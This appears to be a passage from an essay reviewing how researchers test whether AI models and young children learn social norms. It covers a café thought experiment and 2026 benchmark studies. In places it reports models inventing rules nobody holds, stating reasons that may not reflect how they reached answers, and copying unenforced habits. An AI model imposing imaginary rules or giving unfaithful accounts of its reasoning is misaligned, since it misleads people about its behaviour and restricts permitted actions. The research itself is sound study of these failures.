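*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging a model's arguments step by step, because a mere imitation of reasoning should fail when someone questions the particular inferences it depends on. That may be optimistic, since a model trained on many arguments has probably learned many rebuttals too. The language models that added numbers correctly while writing out the wrong working also show that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A more direct check is to change whatever the model cites as its reason. If it says it waits in line because people object to queue-jumpers, researchers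 can test whether it still waits in a café where nobody objects.

### How psychologists test children

Young children can't reliably explain their reasons either, so developmental psychologists often watch what a child does when somebody else breaks a rule. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, had an experimenter show two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple game. A puppet then joined in and made a mistake. Children of both ages protested, and the three-year-olds in particular corrected the puppet, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!" In a control condition, the puppet did the same thing when it wasn't a mistake. Comparing the two conditions shows whether children object to the mistake or just dislike the action.

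*Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games* (Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues, 2009) describes a later experiment that changed only the location. Familiar objects had their ordinary use in one place and a special function in a game in another, so using an object in the ordinary way was a mistake only where the game was played. A child who protested only there couldn't be reacting to the object or the movement.

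Heyes offers a simpler explanation for such protests in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Extending her argument about enforcement, she suggests that these children may only be reacting to an unfamiliar move. Some children have also learned by 18 to 36 months that words such as "No!" and "must" make other people change what they are doing, so using these words doesn't prove that a child has a rule in mind. She proposes testing whether children still protest when the right and wrong moves are equally familiar.

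Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, also ask how much the method can reveal. The rules it uses are constitutive, meaning they define the game. A puppet that ignores them may not be playing the game at all, whereas someone who jumps the queue in a café is still buying coffee.

Children also enforce norms that nobody holds. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt (2016) reported that three-year-olds inferred a norm from one action, although the adult had said and done nothing to suggest a rule, and enforced it when other people "broke" it. This counts against the idea that children enforce only what adults have taught them. But it is hard to count as evidence of sensitivity to norms, because no group required the action, and a robot that behaved the same way would reprimand people who had broken no rule.

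A child's willingness to give up a choice may be better evidence than protest. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party. An adult or another child then recommended different items, either as the conventional choice or as a personal preference. The children gave up their own choice more often when the recommendation was about convention, even when it came from another child, so they weren't just deferring to adults. However, they didn't have to infer the norm, because someone told them what it was.

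A newcomer inferring a norm can usually expect what people do and what they approve of to match. Infants seem to expect this too. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) reports that 11-month-olds' pupil responses indicated surprise when others disapproved of someone who behaved like everybody else, or approved of someone who behaved differently. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014), children saw most of a group do one thing while the group's emotional reactions favoured another. The group's actions influenced the children more than its reactions did.

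### Crossing what is common with what is required

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his co-authors define norms in a way that helps in designing a fuller test. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write a norm as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D records whether people demand the action, permit it or forbid it, f is how strongly they do so, and P is how many of them actually comply.

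Demand and prevalence are separate, so a test can change one and keep the other fixed. Suppose the customers of a simulated café can turn their empty cups upside down before they leave. The practice is invented, so a model is unlikely to recall a rule about it. It is also obviously useless, which matters because a newcomer who can't see how something works may reasonably copy any step that might be necessary. Turning the cup over takes a few seconds that the newcomer would rather spend on something else, so they have a reason not to do it just in case.

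The newcomer watches 100 customers in each of four cafés before finishing its own coffee. The table shows whether each of three kinds of newcomer would then turn its cup over.

| Customers who turn their cups over | Regulars' response to those who don't | Majority-copier | Penalty-avoider, watched | Penalty-avoider, alone | Norm-learner that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Frown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
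| 90 | None | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10 | Frown | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | None | No | No | No | No |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the majority-copier from the norm-learner. Across all four cafés, the copier behaves correctly half the time, but so do a newcomer that always turns its cup over and one that never does. Researchers would need to report each café's result separately, not just the average, to tell these three apart.

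They could also measure how much demand and frequency each influence a newcomer. Let *p* be the probability that it turns its cup over, with C or R for a common or rare practice and F or N for frowns or no frowns:

effect of demand = ½[(p_CF − p_CN) + (p_RF − p_RN)]

effect of frequency = ½[(p_CF − p_RF) + (p_CN − p_RN)]

A pure copier scores 0 for demand and 1 for frequency, while the norm-learner in the table scores 1 for demand and 0 for frequency. A newcomer that turned its cup over 95, 60, 70 and 5 per cent of the time, in the order of the rows, would score 0.50 for demand and 0.40 for frequency. It would be sensitive to the norm but also partly copying others.

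A newcomer that has seen few reactions can reasonably rely in part on how common a practice is. Suppose it estimates from experience that three in four common practices are required, and that people frown at 60 per cent of omissions when a practice is required and 5 per cent when it isn't. If three customers then leave their cups upright and nobody frowns, the probability that the café requires the practice falls from 75 to about 18 per cent. Frequency should therefore influence a norm-learner less as it sees more reactions, whereas its influence on a copier would stay the same.

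Some real groups resemble the café where regulars frown at 90 customers in 100. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that when norms change, people sometimes keep demanding behaviour that has become less common. This café also helps to answer the objection in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Leaving the cup upright is familiar there, so a newcomer that objects to it isn't reacting to unusual behaviour. In the café where turning cups over is merely a habit, the three-year-olds in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* would probably object when they shouldn't. A machine that failed there would be making a mistake that children also seem to make.

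The table is incomplete because frowns are its only evidence of what people demand. Bicchieri's definition and the one in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* both allow for norms without sanctions, so a newcomer should also be able to ask the regulars what they expect, or read a posted sign.

### Testing beyond the four cafés

A learner that has picked up a norm and one that only avoids penalties behave the same way while others in the group are watching. Their behaviour should differ when each is left alone, but the results could still mislead. A learner that breaks the norm may know it but lack the motivation to follow it, and one that follows it may be acting from habit or fear of being found out.

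How the newcomer treats others can be evidence that it is sensitive to a norm, as long as it has nothing to gain. *The emergence of human prosociality* reports that four-year-olds make fair offers in the ultimatum game when the other player might reject an unfair one. Those offers could come from fear of rejection. Five-year-olds give something up to reject unequal splits and seem to be applying a rule that shares should be equal, but they are also the ones who would get the smaller share. A newcomer that objects when a stranger leaves a cup upright has not been treated unfairly itself. It might still be copying the regulars' frowns, which are also a common behaviour, so the test should include offences it has never seen anyone frown at.

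For example, the researchers could move the newcomer to another room with the same regulars and a different kind of cup. It should still turn its cup over, but not in an office or a library unless people there require it too. Norms seem to depend heavily on the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a restaurant, a beach and a boardroom, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do there or isn't allowed to do. They compared the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight settings. Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 came up in only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

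Transfer can also extend from one kind of behaviour to another. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) examines whether children who briefly experience an unfamiliar social setting also infer norms for behaviour they haven't observed there. An agent that only copied particular acts would have no basis for inferring those norms.

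Researchers could also change the norm partway through. If the regulars stopped frowning at upright cups while most customers went on turning theirs over out of habit, a copier would keep turning its cup over, and so would a machine that had stored the old rule permanently. A norm-learner should stop, but not immediately, because omissions sometimes go unpunished even while the norm is in force. If people normally frown at 60 per cent of omissions, three in a row would go unpunished about 6 per cent of the time.

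*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists further abilities that a yes-or-no test misses. An agent has to recognise what context it is in and distinguish prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions. It also needs to know how strongly people demand something, from "suggested" to "required", and use this to choose between conflicting norms. For example, it should leave its cup upright if another customer faints. The paper argues that agents that learn only to match other people's behaviour, or to avoid sanctions, have no representation of a norm and so can't state what they have learned or recognise a conflict. Today's language models, which came after the paper, can easily do both in words, but the facsimile problem remains because those words may not guide their behaviour.

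A test of sensitivity to norms is harder to pass by following a rigid rule if it includes exceptions. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that strict interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm, and that data-driven methods such as reinforcement learning can't capture it without common-sense inference. A robot that joins the end of the queue and then places 30 orders for people who stayed at home follows the letter of the norm but hardly its spirit. A customer who walks past the line to tell the barista that the toaster is on fire breaks the rule without violating its spirit.

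Turning cups over has no purpose, so the café would need a different invented norm to test whether a newcomer understands what a norm is for. Suppose customers have to leave their cups on a red shelf because the barista can't see the tables. One customer hands her cup straight to the barista, and another puts his on the shelf but behind a large plant, where the barista won't find it. A newcomer that understood the purpose would object to the second customer and not the first. If it had never seen either case, it would have to reason from the shelf's purpose. Because that purpose also makes the norm easier to guess from general knowledge, the researchers should include some cafés where people follow the same practice but nobody requires it.

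### Who would accept a pass

If a machine passed all these tests in many invented cafés, defenders of the pattern view would probably accept that it had learned the norms, even if it did so purely by prediction.

On the sanction view, too, the results would count as evidence of normative competence. A machine that failed only when nobody was watching would still be competent on this view, though not compliant.

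Someone who thinks of norms as rules to be inferred would also want to know which rule the machine had inferred, because several could lead to the same choices in these cafés. Testing transfer and exceptions would narrow the possibilities. The Bayesian learner that watched others gather apples might do badly where few people follow the practice, since it treated a norm as something most people obey. Those who want machines to learn how to learn norms would count a pass only if the cafés contained kinds of norm missing from training and the machine learned them from little evidence.

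Defenders of the participation view wouldn't accept passing the tests as sufficient. Any finite set of cafés fits more than one rule, but their main objection is about the machine's standing. The simulated regulars frown because the researchers programmed them to, and afterwards nobody expects the machine to explain itself, apologise or put anything right. The tests could partly meet this objection, for instance by requiring the machine to contest a regular's unfair complaint and give way to a fair one. That would test its ability to treat a complaint as a reason, but a machine could pass every test without anyone in the café holding it responsible for what it did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a strong sense of moral competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others as well as ability, and concludes that current language models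 lack it.

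## Whether current systems can tell an enforced norm from a habit

Two studies from 2026 start from the theory that a norm is whatever a group enforces through sanctions. Each puts a language model into a community that enforces an arbitrary rule and leaves the model to find out what the rule is. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models copy whatever the members do, whether or not anyone requires it. But in *NormGym*, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an unenforced behaviour for the norm when the researchers added one as a distraction.

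### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

Wynn and colleagues had three language-model agents debate hard multiple-choice exam questions. Each agent gave an answer with reasons, and over three rounds the agents read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. Two agents were established members and ran on GPT-5 Nano. The newcomer ran on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning.

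The members share a norm. They send the newcomer their reasoning if its latest message follows the norm; otherwise, each replies only "No response." The reply doesn't indicate which rule the newcomer broke, or even that there is a rule. The newcomer mostly watches at first and takes part more often as the 50 debates go on.

The researchers used 48 norms that are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. Most are instructions taken from a test of how well models follow directions, such as including a check mark, writing fewer than 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. Ten involve made-up words. In one community every message has to begin with "gramblix", and in another members write "drendal" instead of "and".

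In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a memory, which was a record in its prompt of its last ten debates, including what it had sent and received. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent, well below its accuracy when the members shared their reasoning unconditionally. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also mostly failed to follow the norms with only a memory. Wynn and colleagues conclude that remembering past interactions isn't enough, and that a model needs a separate component for working out norms.

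A simpler explanation may lie in the prompt, which asks the newcomer to answer questions and to look for constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage, but never mentions a norm. A model could easily attribute the silence to a bad answer or a technical fault. This is a fair test of whether a model notices unaided that a group has rules, which matters because cafés don't usually announce that they have any, but a poor test of whether it can work out a rule once it is looking for one.

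### Four ways to add a sense of norms

The researchers then tried four designs for what they call a normative module, which rewrites the newcomer's message before it is sent. Direct Edit gives a language model some past conversations and prompts it to make the message consistent with their patterns. In Infer + Edit, the model first writes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit. The Contrastive module compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones to find how they differ. The Theory of Mind module estimates what each member believes the norm to be and how strongly that member is enforcing it, then chooses a rule.

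Direct Edit did best, although it never states a rule. On average, 61 per cent of messages followed the norm. Results for Infer + Edit varied widely with the model running it, from 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B to 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. In a trial on six norms with Qwen3 8B, more elaborate reasoning about other minds barely helped. The Theory of Mind module scored 20.0 per cent, and 21.1 per cent when it also estimated what the members thought of the newcomer.

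Newcomers followed norms that required a small local change, such as adding a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time on average. A model can learn that it must use "true" exactly twice and still miscount, so these low scores may reflect poor execution as well as poor learning.

Execution can't explain all the results, though. With Direct Edit running on Qwen3 8B, the newcomer began its messages with the required word 62 per cent of the time when that word was "gramblix", but less than 2 per cent of the time when it was "zorbax". The two rules differ only in the nonsense word, so the module can't have had a reliable general way of spotting required openings. Wynn and colleagues suggest that such differences may come from how the model splits up words, or from which messages it happened to see.

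Two of the modules also had instructions that conflicted with some of the norms. The Contrastive module's editing prompt allows only plain text without special characters, but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind prompts instruct the model to ignore differences in length, an instruction the researchers acknowledge can be inappropriate for norms about length.

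### Copying what nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the group's norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member also writes entirely in lower case and another often uses exclamation marks. The researchers counted how often the newcomer to the group copied any of these habits.

Newcomers that followed the norm better also tended to copy the habits more, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Newcomers using the Contrastive or Theory of Mind modules, which direct the model's attention to refusals or signs of enforcement, copied habits somewhat less.

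Three of the modules write down the rule they infer, which helps show where the mistake happens. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module found this norm, but also inferred that every message must contain a star and the words "side" and "velmish". It gave these extra requirements purposes, such as using stars for secondary points in a list. In another community, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module missed it and inferred that everyone had to write "velmish", which was only one member's habit.

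These written rules are good evidence that the models confused habits with norms. Direct Edit's copying is weaker evidence. Its prompt asks the model to match the patterns in the conversations and doesn't mention norms or refusals, so copying a habit followed the instructions.

Copying also had little downside for the newcomer. If it includes the lightning bolt, the star and both words, it gets an answer every time, but those answers don't show which of them the members require. To learn that from its own experience, it would have to leave something out and risk a refusal. It did have other evidence, since a member without a given habit still got answers from the other member. But a newcomer with no goal beyond the exam questions has no strong reason to use that evidence as long as copying everything works.

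### When copying is expensive

The researchers therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded habits that would leave little room for anything else if copied. Some members opened with a sonnet. Others set out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps or began with a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z. A sonnet has fourteen lines, so at eight words a line it would take up 112 of the 200 words. A newcomer that could tell the norm from the habits should drop the sonnet and keep the check mark. Children become more selective when copying has a drawback like this, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite.

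Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the best model running the modules, lost more than half of its performance on both measures. The combinations that had copied most in the previous experiment had the largest drops. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even though it hurt their performance, and that what had looked like norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

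Another possible explanation for the fall is the word limit. None of the 48 listed norms requires more than 200 words, so the limit doesn't conflict with any of them. A separate results table includes an unlisted norm of writing more than 200 words, which newcomers followed 2 per cent of the time. The newcomer's ordinary instructions already asked for fewer than 200 words. The limit alone therefore seems unlikely to explain such a large fall, although enforcing the limit is stricter than requesting it. For example, if the limit cut a message short, the newcomer would break a norm of ending with "klomble" even if it had understood the norm.

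A bigger problem is that the researchers changed the limit and the habits at the same time. Long habits fill the members' messages with irrelevant text, and a check mark is harder to notice beneath a sonnet. The modules may have failed to find the norm, rather than found it and failed to drop the sonnet. Testing the limit with ordinary habits, and the long habits without a limit, would distinguish these explanations, but Wynn and colleagues report neither test. They also don't report how often newcomers wrote sonnets, and instead infer from the falling scores that the copying continued. The test with the limit fits their conclusion, but the written rules support it more directly.

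### Fifty hidden norms

In *NormGym*, the newcomer moves around a small grid laid out like a café, among six to ten agents with their own errands. The newcomer has two errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. Completing each one earns it 10 points, and breaking the norm loses it 20. An agent that breaks the norm is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see. Nothing in the grid physically prevents the newcomer from breaking the norm, so it can't discover the rule by being blocked.

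The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step, it chooses a move and records its best guess at the norm. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so there are always sanctions to watch. The researchers then freeze that guess and give the newcomer errands in new situations, some in the same café and others in places such as a bank or a library. They design each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A program that always took the shortest route completed every errand and broke the norm every time.

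A test counts as a joint success if the newcomer completes both errands without a single violation. These are the results in the café:

| Family of norms | Number | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% |
| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
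| Allocation | 11 | No more than two agents in a marked zone | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
| All | 50 | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

The errands were fairly easy, and Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of them. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its joint success from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. What the models learned mostly carried over to new places, and Opus 5 scored 51.3 per cent in layouts it hadn't seen. Four smaller open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

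The researchers also trained ordinary reinforcement-learning networks from scratch, each for a million steps with a single norm. The better of two designs reached a joint success of 12.7 per cent in the café. The networks completed nearly all their errands when there were no penalties, but with penalties they waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they waited on every step. They seem to have learned that moving is risky without learning which moves were forbidden.

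People scored 88 per cent, but that figure isn't an average. The researchers recruited 50 people, who each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, and reported the best performance on each norm. That is about four attempts per norm, and taking the best of four raises the score a great deal. Suppose that each attempt simply succeeds or fails, and that people succeed 41 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is then

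1 − 0.59⁴ ≈ 0.88

so typical participants could have done worse than Opus 5 and still produced this result. The researchers wanted only to check that people could solve the tasks, and the 88 per cent does show that. It doesn't show that people are generally better than the models.

### What the models learned from

To track the learning, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every written guess from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the real norm. Thirty people reviewed a sample of the ratings and agreed with about 70 per cent of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving crosses.

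The newcomer's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw another agent get a cross, and hardly at all after it saw other agents behave acceptably. In one visit, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents mustn't move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a cross. Any one of them was enough to refute the inference, because every violation in *NormGym* draws a cross. The model dropped it only when one of its own moves drew a cross.

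This is a serious weakness in a newcomer, because a café customer who could learn only from glares directed at him would have to break every rule once to learn them all. It also affects the comparison with learners that infer rules from compliance, since these models saw plenty of compliance and made almost no use of it.

But the design may have exaggerated the weakness. Judging by the prompts in the appendix, the model's memory held its last ten steps and up to five earlier ones at which the model itself had received a cross. The picture of the current step showed other agents' crosses, but the memory didn't list them afterwards, so the model could keep that evidence only by mentioning it in its notes. The human participants could remember whatever they had seen, and most reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

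### Training on some norms and testing on others

*NormGym* also examined whether training helps. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate version for each family of norms, so each version was trained on seven to eleven norms and tested on new ones of the same kind. For example, one version was trained on a norm of walking clockwise around the room and later tested on one of walking anticlockwise.

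The model trained on four exercises. In the first, it read a record of a visit and picked the norm from a list. In the second, it chose the best permitted move. In the third, it judged whether another agent's move would break the norm. The fourth combined choosing moves with judging them.

| Exercise | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Joint success in full visits |
|---|---|---|---|
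| Picking the norm | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a move | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging a move | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Choosing and judging | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

All these figures are for norms that the model hadn't practised on. Before training, its joint success was zero. With three tests for each of the 17 norms, there were 51 tests in total, so 13.7 per cent is seven successes and 3.9 per cent is two. The researchers ran each kind of training with a single random seed, so the ranking of the exercises could easily change if they repeated the experiment.

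The trained model could judge four in five moves correctly under an unfamiliar norm, so it had learned something general rather than just memorising its practice norms. But it made little use of this ability when it had to gather the evidence itself over a whole visit. Its guesses still barely changed after it saw other agents break the norm or comply with it.

*NormGym* is only a limited test of whether machines can learn how to learn norms. In theory, meta-learning requires scoring the learner on entire visits to many communities, but *NormGym* rewarded the model for one answer at a single moment in a visit. It did not reward the model for trying a move to see how people would react, or for correcting a bad guess. The model was also small and practised on few norms. A larger model trained on whole visits might do much better, but *NormGym* gives no direct evidence that it would.

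Another limitation was that most agents in the training communities followed the norm, so a model could often earn its reward by doing what its neighbours did, as in the example of the empty cups.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*NormGym* includes a small test for imitation. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra behaviour that nobody enforced, such as leaving by the same door in some communities or pausing after each move in others. The model still scored 100 per cent on six of the eight norms, and it never named the extra behaviour as the norm.

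That looks like the opposite of what Wynn and colleagues found, but the studies differ in several ways that could produce different results:

| | Wynn and colleagues | *NormGym* imitation test |
|---|---|---|
| Model inferring the norm | Mostly small or mid-sized | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Sanction | An unexplained refusal | A red cross on the offender |
| Behaviour to sort through | A whole message | One of five possible actions |
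| Unenforced behaviour | Habits of individual members | One behaviour shared by everyone |
| Norms tested | Norms of many kinds, some very hard for the models | Eight that the model had already mastered |

An obvious difference between the studies is the models they used. Wynn and colleagues report average scores with the modules for GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B. The small models in *NormGym* hardly learned any norms, so the researchers could not have given them the same imitation test. But the largest of Wynn and colleagues' three models also copied habits, so size alone may not solve the problem.

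The sanctions differed just as much. In *NormGym*, an agent has only five actions to choose from, and a red cross appears on it as soon as it makes a forbidden move. In *Reading the Room*, a refused message may contain 150 words, any of which could be the reason for the refusal. The habits in *Reading the Room* also came from the same list as the norms, so a required star looks identical to a habitual one. The extra behaviours in *NormGym* were less like the norms they accompanied. For instance, when the norm concerned where to sit, the extra behaviour concerned when to move.

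Choosing norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered also made success more likely. A customer who has worked out that people queue along the left wall won't be confused if they all happen to wear coats, but someone who is still guessing might be. To find out how often habits mislead a model, the researchers would also need to add habits to norms that it learns only some of the time.

Even with these easy norms, the model did worse on the two that forbade a particular door. In one of those communities, it missed the rule about the door and instead inferred nonexistent rules about queuing and giving way from the agents' habit of pausing, though it didn't call pausing itself a norm.

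The models also produced many unfounded rules when the researchers hadn't added any distractions. Opus 5 often finished a visit with four or more rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted as judge, found that 43 per cent of the rules Opus 5 stated had no basis in the real norm and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. In one café, Opus 5 correctly inferred that the queue bends to the left, but also stated that agents had to leave by a certain route and keep out of several areas. Not all these rules are copied habits, but they resemble the surplus rules that the Bayesian newcomer inferred from watching others gather apples.

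*NormGym* measures joint success, which hardly penalises a model for following rules that nobody holds. A newcomer that needlessly avoids a doorway takes a little longer but still completes its errands and passes. Opus 5 could therefore earn the highest score while following several such rules. Wynn and colleagues, by contrast, would count a needless star as an error. The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because a model can find the real norm and also add imaginary ones.

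Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek worked on both studies, and Hadfield helped to develop the theory behind them. This overlap helps to explain why neither study includes a norm that people hold without enforcing, though it is no reason to distrust the results. The studies cover the café where people share a habit that nobody minds, but not the one where the regulars frown at what most customers do.

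### Tests by other groups

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) found in *LoSoNA* that models adapt to a group much better if someone tells them to look for its norms. They tested eight models on 38 invented group chats, each with an unstated norm. In one, friends respond to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. In another, friends answer yes-or-no questions with a single word. The model reads the conversation and writes the next message. While building the test, the researchers discarded chats in which Gemini 3 Pro already followed the norm without seeing any examples of it.

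Without a hint, the eight models followed the norm in 33.2 per cent of the chats on average. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, the average rose to 46.1 per cent. Almost all the gain came from a few models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8 to 84.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4 to 81.6, while GPT-5.5 barely changed and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. A Gemini model judged all the answers, so Gemini's own score should be read with some caution.

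The hint did not reveal the norm, so Gemini and Fable must have been able to infer many of these norms but, without the hint, either did not infer them or did not act on them. This supports the simpler explanation of why newcomers with only a memory failed in *Reading the Room*. The prompts in *NormGym* include an explicit instruction to infer the group's norm, which probably helped the model.

Nobody in the *LoSoNA* chats objects to anything, so a model could pass by matching how the others write. The test measures how well models pick up a local pattern, but it can't show whether they know that anyone requires it. A related benchmark, *SCENE* (2026), scores models on whether they read signs of disapproval in group chats.

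Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, asked the models directly. They had 12 agents play a game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, every agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the group shared it equally. An agent got back only 0.4 points for each point it put in, so it earned the most points by keeping everything, although everyone did better if they all contributed. After each round, the agents privately reported what they thought a typical contribution was and what they thought was socially acceptable. These two questions correspond roughly to Bicchieri's two expectations, though the second left out what the agents thought others expected of them.

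Just asking these questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model. The agents' answers went into their later prompts, so the questions probably worked partly as a hint, like the one in *LoSoNA*. The agents came to agree more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable, which suggests they were not just giving the same answer twice.

The agents' contributions also moved towards both answers. An agent's next contribution rose by about 0.21 points for each point its contribution fell below what it called acceptable, compared with 0.17 for each point below what it called typical. This is modest evidence that the agents' judgements of what was acceptable influenced their contributions separately from their judgements of what was typical. But the agents were developing their own practice, so there was no established norm for them to get right or wrong,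 and all four models were small or old. GPT-4o-mini was also an exception, as its contributions moved towards what it called typical but not towards what it called acceptable, and about a quarter of the time it reported no standard of acceptability.
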